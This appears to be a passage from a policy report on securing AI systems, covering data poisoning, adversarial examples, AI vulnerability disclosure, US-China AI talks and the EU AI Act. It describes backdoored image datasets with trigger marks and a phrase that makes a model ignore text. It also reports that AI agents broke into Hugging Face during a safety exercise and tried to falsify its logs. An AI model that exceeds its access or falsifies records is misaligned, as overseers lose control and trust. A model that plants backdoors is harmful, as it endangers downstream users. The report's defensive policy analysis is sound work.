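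CNAS adapts several of these ideas to military AI, including an agreement on incidents involving autonomous vehicles, with common rules of behaviour, notice of deployments in disputed areas and perhaps a hotline between armed forces. Such an agreement could help after an attack on a model. If an adversarial pattern caused a Chinese naval drone to turn towards an American ship, Chinese officers could explain that nobody had ordered the manoeuvre. The Americans would not have to believe this explanation, but they could weigh it alongside the drone's movements.

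CNAS also suggests that armed forces publish how they test their AI, without revealing what it can do. A country known for careful testing might find it easier to persuade others that a failure was an accident. But better testing also makes a rival's weapons more effective, and CNAS does not settle whether a reliable enemy system is more dangerous than an accident-prone one. Joint civilian research on robustness would raise the same dilemma.

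CNAS also proposes marking autonomous vehicles with paint, lights or radio signals, which would create a new target for deception. It accepts that markings are useful only if states have strong reasons to use them honestly. If software read the markings, an enemy could also look for adversarial patterns that imitate them.

UNIDIR's report *AI and International Security* (Puscas, 2023) identifies the problem more directly. It treats intentional attacks on how AI systems learn or act, including poisoning and adversarial examples, as a category separate from ordinary failures and user mistakes. However, the report was a first stage meant to map risks, and it proposes no measures for any of them.

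The most practical list comes from a workshop that OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley organised for companies, academics and think tanks. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes the workshop's proposals, which include hotlines, incident sharing, joint red teaming and crisis simulations. It excludes cyber risks because other forums already dealt with them. Two of the best-known sets of proposals therefore do not properly cover attacks on AI, since the workshop's measures do not address them and the UNIDIR report describes them without offering measures.

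Some of the workshop's ideas apply easily to data poisoning. Countries that share incident reports could include poisoned datasets, and Shoker and colleagues suggest a body like the national computer emergency response teams. They also admit that nobody has settled what counts as an incident or why a company or government would report one. Anonymising reports or sending them through a trusted third party might help. Joint exercises require less trust than sharing incident reports. More than 2,000 specialists from 32 countries practised cyber defence in NATO's annual Locked Shields exercise in 2022. Organisers could add a scenario in which several allies discover that they share a poisoned model.

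Model cards, documents that describe a model's abilities and limits, are a weaker measure. Outsiders struggle to check them, and governments may exaggerate or understate what a military model can do. A card would also omit any backdoor its writers did not know about.

Hotlines between states can go unanswered in a crisis. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, the Chinese armed forces declined a call from US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. Shoker and colleagues report one researcher's explanation that Chinese officers try above all to avoid blame, while their American counterparts put more weight on preventing escalation. If that is right, a hotline for asking about suspected sabotage may work only if answering does not look like an admission of guilt.

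### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The largest test of such measures is under way between Washington and Beijing. Their officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the meeting stalled. A two-year freeze followed, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to restart the talks (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the purpose at the time as keeping powerful models away from non-state groups.

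At a second summit in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House text, which uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that neither side explained what would count as an incident or what it would tell the other. On 10 November, Bessent still spoke of the channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

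The public descriptions of the planned US-China AI incident channel mention neither data poisoning nor adversarial examples. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to deal with harm that AI causes. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that enters computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, gives the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson would include deliberate attacks that use AI. An attack on an AI model differs from these cases because the attacker may not need AI and the damage may stay hidden for months.

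Some incidents could still give the United States and China reason to warn each other. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to falsify its logs. Developers around the world, including in China, download models and datasets from the Hugging Face website. An intruder able to change those files could poison both countries' models at once, so an early warning would help both governments. By contrast, if the Pentagon found poisoned data in a dataset that only its own contractors used, it would have little reason to tell Beijing.

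Triolo points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold. For poisoning, a threshold based on visible damage would trigger reports too late. One based on exposure might work better, such as a confirmed alteration to any dataset or model that developers in both countries use. MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to focus on shared technical risks, including cybersecurity threats and reliability failures. That agenda could cover both adversarial examples and data poisoning without requiring either country to disclose its military models.

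Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement would also do little against a manipulated model, since humans were involved throughout when a chatbot's error nearly sent US forces onto a Chinese ship.

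### Who would know, and who would be blamed

Arms inspectors can count missiles, but checking that an intelligence service has not poisoned a dataset would require access to its secret operations, which no government will grant. For autonomous vehicles, whose code outsiders can't read, CNAS suggests watching what the vehicles do and comparing it with agreed rules. Outsiders can observe a printed adversarial pattern in the same way, but they usually can't observe poisoning. Most of the evidence of poisoning therefore has to come from the victims, whose data provenance records are the closest thing to an inspection system.

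Discovering that a dataset has been poisoned does not reveal who did it. If the maintainer of an image collection finds that someone bought several lapsed domains and replaced 1,000 pictures hosted on them, the purchase records may lead to a false name and a prepaid card. An intelligence agency might link the buyer to a foreign government, but publishing its evidence could expose an informant. The operation may also have happened years earlier, or the buyer may have left clues that point to somebody else.

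The proof a government needs should depend on what it intends to do. It needs only a reasonable suspicion to ask a question through a private channel. It should have evidence that allies can examine before it publicly accuses another state, and stronger evidence before it retaliates. Countries could agree on these standards in advance, even if they expect to disagree about particular cases. They could also warn users about poisoned data immediately, before determining who is responsible.

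Many possible poisoners are not states. The organisers of Poison Fountain have made no promise to anyone, and criminals could poison a model for money. Norms between states can affect such people only through the governments that have power over them. The 2015 experts recommended that states respond to requests to stop malicious activity from their territory when it targets another country's critical infrastructure. Extending this recommendation to cover attacks on widely used datasets would make it harder for a government to avoid responsibility by blaming supposedly independent hackers. It would not help much if the attackers were anonymous or lived in a country that refused to cooperate.

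Governments that sign an agreement may also cheat. CNAS recalls that submarines made older rules for attacking merchant ships impractical, because a submarine that surfaced to obey them risked destruction. By the end of the First World War, unrestricted submarine warfare had replaced those rules. A state that gave up data poisoning while its rival continued in secret would face a similar disadvantage. CNAS adds that democracies may be more exposed, since their bureaucracies tend to make them keep the agreements they sign.

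Yet a norm can change behaviour without catching every offender. Suppose a poisoning operation is worth 10 points to a government, and exposure would cost it 40 points in lost trust and retaliation. If p is the chance of exposure, the operation is worthwhile on average only when

p × 40 < 10

or when p is below 25%. Detection therefore does not have to be certain to deter. If better defences cut the operation's value to 4 points, a 10% chance of exposure is enough. A norm works mainly on the cost of exposure, by giving other countries an agreed reason to object. These figures are invented, and they would change in a war, when the value of disabling an enemy's weapons rises and a government already under attack has less reputation to protect.

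Unverified or loosely verified promises have a mixed record. China and India agreed to limit the use of force along their disputed border but still had deadly clashes there in 2020. However, CNAS reports that both sides mostly avoided firearms, which probably reduced deaths. US and Chinese forces kept having dangerous encounters at sea and in the air after agreements in 1998 and 2014. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which provided for no routine inspections, but secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme.

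This history is a reason to favour norms that are easy to keep and remain worthwhile even if another state cheats. A promise not to poison civilian datasets nearly meets that standard for a country whose own companies train on them. CNAS similarly argues that a state may want human control of nuclear weapons for its own safety, whatever its rivals do. A country that relies on civilian datasets could announce its policy alone and invite others to follow. But CNAS also warns that a state damages both its credibility and the norm if its actions plainly contradict its words. A government that renounced attacks on civilian data and then poisoned a public dataset to compromise one army's detector would give every other country that had joined it an excuse to do the same.

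## How knowledge of AI vulnerabilities is shared

The UN norm that encourages states to report vulnerabilities depends on somebody being able to receive a report and act on it. Over about 30 years, software engineers have developed a routine for this called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds a weakness reports it privately to those who can fix it, and gives them time to do so before publishing it. The routine works best when a flaw has one owner and one fix, but a flaw in a model or its training data often has several owners and no complete fix.

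### How engineers report ordinary software flaws

Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, divide the work into six stages: discovery, report intake, analysis, coordination, disclosure and response. For a flaw in a program that stores hospital X-rays, they would run roughly like this:

1. A researcher discovers that a malformed image file lets an intruder run commands on the hospital's computer.
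2. She reports this privately to the vendor, usually through a web form or email address. Many vendors promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow their rules, and some pay rewards, called bug bounties.
3. The vendor reproduces the fault and judges how serious it is.
4. The vendor writes a patch. If other companies use the same code, or the vendor does not answer, a neutral coordinator can bring everyone together.
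5. After an agreed period, often 90 days, the researcher and the vendor publish the flaw along with the patch.
6. Hospitals check whether they run the affected version and install the patch.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which began in 1999, gives each published flaw an identifier, such as CVE-2023-29374, so that everyone can tell they are discussing the same problem. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, explain that approved organisations assign the identifiers within their own areas, as the Apache Software Foundation does for its open-source projects. MITRE, the US non-profit that manages the programme, settles disputes.

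The US National Vulnerability Database is meant to add a standard product name, the type of weakness and a severity score to each entry. A hospital's technicians, for example, can check the product name against their list of installed products and use the score to decide what to patch first. Publishing a flaw also informs attackers, but a hospital that has installed the patch is safe from it.

### Why AI flaws fit this routine badly

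Everyone expects an AI model to make some mistakes, so one wrong answer does not prove that it has a flaw. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a malware detector whose developer openly states that it misses 10% of malicious files. If a researcher tests 100 malicious files chosen at random, the detector should miss about 10, with a typical variation of

√(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3

If a detector normally misses 10% of files, 20 misses in a random sample of 100 would be good evidence of a flaw, because chance alone would produce that many only about once in 500 tests. But a researcher who tried 1,000 files would expect about 100 misses, and could present 20 of them alongside 80 correct detections as if they were a random sample. The developer therefore has to know how the researcher chose the files. A report is more useful if it describes a repeatable way to evade the detector, because the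 normal error rate can't explain that.

It can also be unclear what counts as an attack. Musser, Lohn and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) that sunglasses, which people wear for ordinary reasons, also make a face harder for software to recognise.

Many models share the same weaknesses, so a separate identifying number for each model would give users little information. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024) note in *Position* that virtually every model is potentially open to known types of attack. A report that someone had used a particular pattern against an image model would be more informative than a report that the model is vulnerable to adversarial examples.

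Fixes are often expensive or partial. Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, recount that OpenAI found a bug in its GPT-3 language model but decided it was not serious enough to justify retraining the model, which would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. They also describe a competition to protect image models against adversarial examples. The winning entry trained on more than a billion additional images. Its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and attacks still succeeded more than half the time. A defence can also create another weakness, since making it harder to hide a tank from a model may make it easier to trick the model into detecting tanks that do not exist.

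Users may also have different versions of the same model. A phone whose face recognition keeps adjusting to its owner could have a weakness that no other phone has. A company that runs its model online may update it without telling anyone, so a researcher can no longer reproduce the fault she reported. If the model is secret, only its owner can check the report.

The CVE programme has handled AI vulnerabilities inconsistently. By early 2024, according to Cattell and colleagues, MITRE recognised only two CVE entries for machine-learning systems. One involved a language model that an attacker could use to run code on the host computer, which is close to an ordinary software flaw. The other involved a Proofpoint email filter. An attacker who collected enough of the filter's scores could train a copy of it and use the copy to design messages that would get through. Limiting the information the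 filter gave out made this harder. A coordinator publicly warned of a similar weakness in Cylance's malware detector, but that weakness received no CVE number.

### One poisoned dataset, five developers

An invented case shows where the routine fails. Volunteers maintain a public list of web addresses for training pictures. A researcher discovers that someone has taken over several lapsed domains and replaced 1,000 of the pictures. In the new pictures, trucks with a small painted mark are labeled "building". Five developers have used the collection.

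| Developer | How the poison reached it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Company selling image recognition online | Trained on the poisoned pictures | Block images that contain the mark, then retrain |
| University laboratory that gives its model away | Trained on the poisoned pictures | Withdraw the model and release a clean one, but not recall old copies |
| Start-up that fine-tuned the university's model | Inherited the fault without downloading the pictures | Switch models, or wait for the clean one and fine-tune again |
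| Defence contractor building a vehicle detector | Trained on the poisoned pictures | Return to an earlier version, cross-check with radar, then retrain |
| Relief agency counting vehicles after floods | It did not, because the agency downloaded the pictures before the domains changed hands | Confirm that its copy is clean |

The researcher should tell the volunteers first, because they can remove the addresses and protect everyone who downloads the collection later. But the volunteers have no record of who has already downloaded it. They might find the company and the university through published papers, but the contractor does not advertise its data sources. The start-up may not know that it depends on the collection. Bieringer and colleagues recommend an AI bill of materials, a list of the models and data inside a product, which would make it possible to trace the fault from the university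 to the start-up and pass on a warning.

The four affected developers then have to find out whether the poison worked. In this case they can add the mark to clean pictures of trucks and see whether the label changes. The effect of poison without a trigger would be harder to establish, because finding a bad picture in the training data does not prove that it caused a particular error.

Developers need a list of the poisoned pictures to retrain safely, but anyone who opens those pictures can see the mark and use it against models that still contain the backdoor. Removing the pictures from the web would not solve this, because older copies of the collection still circulate.

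Whether to publish the list immediately depends largely on how many users nobody can reach in private. Suppose that each affected developer needs two months to repair its model after hearing the details. The original poisoner has a 2% chance of attacking any unrepaired model in a given month, and publication raises the total risk to 10% because other attackers learn the trigger. There are four known developers to repair and N unknown ones, who will hear only when the list comes out. The expected number of attacks is

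publish now: (4 + N) × 2 × 0.10 = 0.8 + 0.2N

wait two months: 4 × 2 × 0.02 + N × (2 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.10) = 0.16 + 0.24N

Immediate publication and delay do equal harm when N, the number of unknown users, is 16. Above that threshold, delay does more harm because it leaves too many people exposed to the original poisoner, while below it immediate publication helps attackers more than defenders. The threshold would fall to four if the poisoner were more active, with a 5% monthly chance of attacking each model.

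The researcher can ease this choice by publishing in stages. She could first send the full list to the developers she can find, while the volunteers publicly name the collection and the dates of the affected downloads. Users she couldn't find could then stop using their models or ask for the list. Some attackers would still search old copies for the mark, but searching would take them longer than reading a published list.

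Carlini's team did not face this choice when it warned maintainers about lapsed domains, because nobody seemed to have used the domains to poison data and there were no poisoned models to repair.

### Proposals for a better system

*Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a 2021 working paper by Dempsey and Grotto, proposed bringing AI into the existing system for disclosing and managing vulnerabilities. Dempsey (2021), in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a dilemma in doing so. AI models are software, so security policies should already cover them, but many organisations will not realise this unless the policies mention AI. Dempsey and Grotto therefore recommended treating AI as covered and amending the policies to say so. For example, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could announce that its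 order requiring federal agencies to accept vulnerability reports applies to AI systems. Government purchasing contracts and software component lists could also state that they cover AI.

Lohn and Hoffman were more concerned about what a report should contain and who should receive it. They argued that users need to hear about a weakness too, because vendors often cannot fix the model. A phone's owner can then turn off face recognition, and a security team can add another sensor. They also wanted reports to include working attacks, because users with customised models have no other reliable way to test whether those models are vulnerable. They considered this less risky than publishing attacks on ordinary software, because attacks on AI tended to fail outside the laboratory.

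That last argument is now less convincing for language models than for printed patterns, because attacks computed on open models have worked on commercial chatbots.

Musser and colleagues reported on a workshop of industry, academic, legal and government specialists held in July 2022. Most participants thought the CVE system, severity scores and coordinated disclosure were broad enough for many AI flaws, and saw no need for a separate process. They were more worried that companies had nowhere safe to tell one another about attacks. Participants from both industry and government said they would benefit from regular exchanges, but that policy and workplace culture hindered this. Many also opposed telling the public about every vulnerability. Support for extending existing practice is somewhat narrower than the number of papers suggests, because Dempsey, Lohn and Spring all helped organise this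 workshop and write its report.

Cattell and colleagues proposed a separate process, coordinated flaw disclosure. It would cover any unexpected behaviour outside the purpose and limits that the developer sets out in a model card, including bias as well as security problems. A user would submit examples of bad output, and the developer would accept or reject the report. The user could then appeal to an independent panel, which could look at the developer's confidential test data. Software would retest accepted examples whenever the model changed, in case the fault returned.

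The panel would address an imbalance, since the developer is often the only party able to verify a complaint. But the developer also writes the model card that the panel uses as its standard, so it could exclude all adversarial examples by declaring that its model has no protection against them. The proposal partly addresses this by extending the model's scope to any use that becomes common, whether or not the developer intended it. AI Village, the hacker group where the idea began, acknowledged in *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* that the process was mostly untested and described plans to try parts of it at a public red-teaming event.

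Bieringer and colleagues go furthest, arguing that adapting the existing processes will fail. They want an independent body to oversee reports of AI security incidents. Organisations would collect harmful inputs and share them in batches instead of disclosing each one separately, so that every developer could use them the next time it strengthened its model. A company that could not reveal its own model would identify the cause of the fault and reproduce the fault on a public model. This depends on finding the true cause, which Bieringer and colleagues admit may be impossible.

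The proposals would help the five developers in different ways.

| Proposal | What it would add in the poisoned-dataset case | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Dempsey and Grotto | Federal rules and contracts that expressly cover the contractor's model | The volunteers are outside those rules |
| Lohn and Hoffman | A warning for customers, with a working trigger for testing | Attackers can use the trigger too |
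| Musser and colleagues | A trusted forum for warning members before publication | The start-up may not belong |
| Cattell and colleagues | An appeal if the company denies that its model is faulty | Each model needs its own report |
| Bieringer and colleagues | A shared batch of poisoned pictures and a body to distribute it | Somebody has to fund that body, and developers have to trust it |

Later work on third-party reporting is aimed at closing some of these gaps. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes calls for a standard report format, legal protection for outside researchers, and relays that pass reports along the supply chain. A relay would help the start-up most, because it depends on the university to pass on the warning.

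Much of the disagreement disappears once the type of flaw is clear. The CVE system can handle a bug in the software that runs a model. It could also give a poisoned dataset a common identifier, but someone would still have to trace the models trained on that dataset. Image models are already known to be vulnerable to adversarial examples, so the most valuable information about these is which attacks people are actually using.

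### What AI companies agree to hear about

Piao and colleagues also measured how ready companies are to receive reports, in a study for the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium, a leading academic conference. They searched the main bug-bounty platforms and the websites of 264 AI vendors drawn from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. They found no way to report a vulnerability to 96 of the vendors (36%). The other 168 had policies ranging from a bare contact address to detailed rules with rewards. Only 48 of the 264 vendors (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities.

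The researchers sorted the vendors into three groups. The 46 "proactive" ones, typically companies that build models, explained which reports of AI vulnerabilities they wanted. Another 115 had policies that did not mention such reports, so people who found a flaw had to guess whether theirs would be accepted. The remaining 103 rejected reports of AI vulnerabilities or had no reporting channel.

Policies that did address AI treated different problems very differently.

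| Problem | How often policies accepted reports of it |
|---|---|
| Breaches of ordinary security goals, such as unauthorised access to data | 91% |
| Copying a model by questioning it repeatedly | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) | 27% |
| Hallucination (inventing facts) | 17% |

Even if all 48 vendors that mentioned AI had taken a position on adversarial examples, the 80% would represent only about 38 companies, or 15% of the sample.

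Hallucinations happen too often for a security team to investigate each one, so companies have some reason to exclude them from their policies. But the exclusions also affect which harms companies hear about. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving these vendors. Most of the incidents concerned harmful content, whereas the policies and academic research focused on technical attacks.

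The study examined what companies wrote, so it cannot show how they treat the reports they receive, which may be better or worse than their statements or silence suggest. Piao and colleagues cite an earlier case in which researchers told several companies that an invisible change to text could mislead their language software, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time. The sample consisted of businesses that sell AI products, so it reveals little about the volunteers and universities that maintain public datasets.

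### Catalogues, databases and a planned sharing centre

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI, with case studies. Security teams can use it to plan tests and to describe attacks in shared terms. ATLAS does not warn the users of a particular model that somebody has poisoned it.

Other databases collect incidents, but most cover far more than attacks on models. In an updated version of their paper, Bieringer and colleagues counted the entries in these databases as of June 2025.

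| Collection | Entries | Where the entries come from |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI incidents monitor | More than 4,500 | Research papers and the media |
| huntr, a bug-bounty platform | More than 1,500 | Direct submissions |
| AI Incident Database | More than 1,000 | Research papers and the media |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | 53 | Research papers and the media |
| MITRE case studies | 31 | Research papers and the media |

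These totals don't measure how common attacks are. The two largest media-based collections include accidents, bias and people using AI to harm others, while huntr's entries are mostly conventional security flaws. If a company discovers a backdoor and doesn't disclose it, the incident will not appear in any database built from news reports. MITRE has also started an initiative for sharing AI incidents, which Bieringer and colleagues describe as the only one devoted to AI security.

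CISA published a playbook in January 2025 that explains how companies can tell the agency and its partners about AI security incidents and vulnerabilities. It includes checklists of what to report. The contractor in the example could use it to report the poisoned pictures, but the playbook does not require anyone to do so.

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security. Banking, electricity and other industries already have such centres, where members exchange warnings in confidence. The AI-ISAC is still only a plan, but it could become the trusted forum that participants in Musser's workshop wanted. A centre for large companies would not reach many people who need warnings, including the university laboratory and the volunteers.

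### Gold Eagle deals with a different problem

The US government's newest clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, handles flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, such as a bug in a web browser. Advanced models can search code for mistakes much faster than people can, and vendors may receive more reports than they can check. Backdoors in the models themselves are outside the clearinghouse's purpose.

The White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in July. Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* says that Executive Order 14409 told the Treasury to create it in consultation with other departments and in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. According to Mondaq, the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage it. Gold Eagle checks incoming reports, removes duplicates and helps decide which flaws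 to fix first, then passes the reports on through VINCE, the platform CISA already uses for coordinated disclosure. People who find flaws without AI are supposed to keep using VINCE directly.

The White House's Gold Eagle initiative coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). At the launch, officials had not explained how they would protect sensitive data. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government had oversold the programme, though it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

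The clearinghouse could still help protect AI indirectly. Models run on ordinary software libraries, and a bug in one of these could let an intruder alter training data or steal a model's parameters. Gold Eagle might help get such bugs fixed, but it would do nothing about the 1,000 poisoned pictures, because they contain no faulty code.

### Legal protection for those who share

A company that reports an attack may worry that customers will sue, regulators will investigate, or competitors will see its secrets. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (usually called CISA 2015 because the agency has the same initials) reduces these risks. It protects companies from liability when they follow its rules for sharing information about cyber threats and defences with the government or one another. According to Mondaq, it also offers confidentiality and some protection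 from antitrust law and regulatory enforcement.

Congress has repeatedly extended CISA 2015 for short periods. The law expired on 30 September 2025, took effect again on 12 November and lapsed for several days after 30 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026). In September 2026, Congress extended it again, to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). In early December, it was still in force but had not received a long-term renewal.

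A defence bill passed by the House of Representatives would extend the cyber information-sharing law to 2035 and add a definition of AI (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on free speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Industry groups warned in July that a lapse would put the Gold Eagle clearinghouse at risk because it relies on the law's protections (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026).

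Even if renewed, the 2015 law would leave some questions about AI open. It was written for threats to computer systems, and it fits a report of a hacked training server better than a report that a model has an unusual error rate. It protects the act of sharing, so a company could still be sued over harm caused by its poisoned model.

Independent researchers also worry about the US law against computer hacking. Musser and colleagues explain that much of this law depends on whether someone gained unauthorised access, which many attacks on AI do not require. A researcher who sends strange questions to a public chatbot may not have broken the law, but cannot be certain. The workshop advised against a new law on "AI hacking" because it could easily become too broad, and preferred to let the courts decide cases as they arose. In the meantime, a researcher's surest protection is a company policy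 that invites testing, which the 96 vendors with no reporting channel do not offer.

### When a government finds the flaw

An intelligence agency that discovers a flaw may prefer to keep it secret and use it. The United States government decides whether to disclose such flaws under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017. Agencies bring newly discovered flaws to a board of officials from across the government. The board weighs the danger to American users against the value of the flaw for intelligence, policing and military operations. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision each year.

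This approach assumes that telling the vendor will usually lead to a patch. Lohn and Hoffman note that US policy states this expectation, and that Britain's stated policy is not to disclose flaws in software that is unsupported or "vulnerable-by-design". Britain reasons that fixing one flaw in such software does not make it secure. The same reasoning could justify keeping nearly every AI weakness secret, because so few models are secure. Lohn and Hoffman would instead count protective steps, such as adding a sensor, as a reason to disclose even when no patch exists.

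The choice between disclosing a flaw and keeping it secret is especially difficult when a country's own forces use the model. For example, an American agency might find a phrase that makes a freely available language model ignore part of an intelligence report, when a foreign army and several Pentagon contractors have all built on that model. With ordinary software, the agency could keep the flaw secret and leave both sides exposed, or disclose it and let both sides install the patch. With the language model, it could also quietly tell the contractors to filter out the phrase, leaving the foreign army vulnerable.

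That option is unreliable. A filter for one phrase may not stop a similar one, and the foreign army might find the weakness by testing its own copy. The agency may not know every American product that contains the model. Each contractor it tells increases the chance of a leak, and hospitals and allies that do not know about the weakness remain exposed.

A few changes could make the existing process work better for AI. The board would need a record of which government systems use each model, including versions that contractors have fine-tuned. It should ask whether users could protect themselves, as well as whether the vendor could issue a patch. It should also review a secret flaw whenever a developer is about to train a new model on the same data, since after a year's delay, the flaw could be in another generation of products.

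Secrecy can also block a warning that the government wants to give. If the contractor in the dataset example discovers the poisoned pictures while testing a classified vehicle detector, its findings may be classified too, which would prevent it from emailing the volunteers. Officials could still give the volunteers the addresses of the poisoned pictures without revealing which system had trained on them. They would be far less willing to do so if their own government had planted the pictures, because a warning would end the operation as well as protect civilian users.

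## Laws and standards that require protection

Governments can also require developers to protect their models before anyone attacks them, whereas sharing information about a flaw helps only after somebody has found it. In 2019 Comiter proposed an early version of this idea, AI security compliance programmes, modelled on the security rules that the payment card industry imposes on businesses that take cards.

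### Comiter's compliance programmes

An organisation would begin with a suitability test before building an AI system. It would consider the system's value, how easily someone could attack it, how much damage an attack would do, what the organisation would lose without it, and whether anything other than AI could do the job. A filter that removes extremist videos from a social network would pass the test, because an attack would at worst leave the network without a working filter, and people alone could not check so many uploads. Software that identifies enemy aircraft by their radar signatures might fail, because the enemy can record its own aircraft's signatures and use them to design an attack without stealing any data.

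During development, the organisation would encrypt its datasets and models, keep data private by default, and watch for users who seemed to be probing the model for weaknesses. It would write response plans in advance. It would also keep a map of which systems share data or models, so that if someone found poisoned data in one dataset, staff would know immediately which systems to check.

Comiter wanted to make these steps compulsory for government AI, for companies that sell AI to the government, and for private uses in which an attack could be disastrous, such as self-driving cars. Existing regulators would enforce them in their own industries. Since no developer can block every attack, regulators would expect "reasonable efforts". They could treat a company more leniently after an attack if it had carried out its suitability test in good faith.

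The programmes would make it harder for outsiders to check AI for bias, because these checks often rely on published data and models, which attackers can use too. Comiter suggested that a trusted third party could do the checks in private.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. "Where appropriate", providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, and adversarial examples.

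A provider is whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A system is high-risk if it has a listed use, such as recognising faces, screening job applicants, policing or running the electricity supply. AI is also high-risk in products, such as medical devices, that already need an outside assessment under safety laws.

Software that recommends warfarin doses would probably count as a medical device. A model that forecasts electricity demand is harder to classify, because the listed use covers only "safety components". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, clarifies that software meant only to improve performance or efficiency has no safety function. Such software can still qualify as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property, so a grid operator and a regulator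 could reasonably disagree about the forecasting model.

Article 15 does not apply directly to self-driving cars, one of Comiter's main examples, because vehicles have their own safety legislation. The EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under that legislation. The July amendments created a similar arrangement for industrial machinery.

The word "appropriate" leaves providers a lot of discretion. A border camera that anyone can walk past needs protection against printed adversarial patterns, while a hospital's dosing software mainly needs protection against false patient records. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found shortcomings in these provisions and looked to technical standards and benchmarks to connect the legal terms with machine-learning research.

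CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft from two European standards bodies, is supposed to supply the missing detail. It has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each attack. Other clauses cover testing for resistance to poisoning and adversarial examples, how much testers should assume the attacker knows, and what counts as a pass. The draft uses "data poisoning" more broadly than most researchers do, to include corrupted documents that a system looks up after training.

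The draft does not guarantee protection against every attack. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure and justify the choice in its documentation. This flexibility is sensible while defences are immature, but the outcome then depends on how critically someone reads the justification.

The draft standard went out for public consultation on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) had decided that AI Act standards could skip the final vote if the consultation went well. Comments from the consultation would in that case have to wait for the next version. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the Commission must review a published standard and cite it in the EU's Official Journal before a provider that follows it gains the legal presumption that its system complies.

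These delays are one reason for the July amendments. Article 15 was due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. It will now apply to them from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, and companies may keep selling new units of the same design. A manufacturer could therefore launch a medical device with a poisoned image model in July 2028 and keep selling it without meeting Article 15, although medical-device law would still apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

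Most providers of AI systems for listed uses will assess their own systems. Outside bodies will mainly check biometric systems, such as face recognition, and AI in products that already need an outside assessment. National authorities can investigate and fine providers afterwards.

### Models sold to both markets

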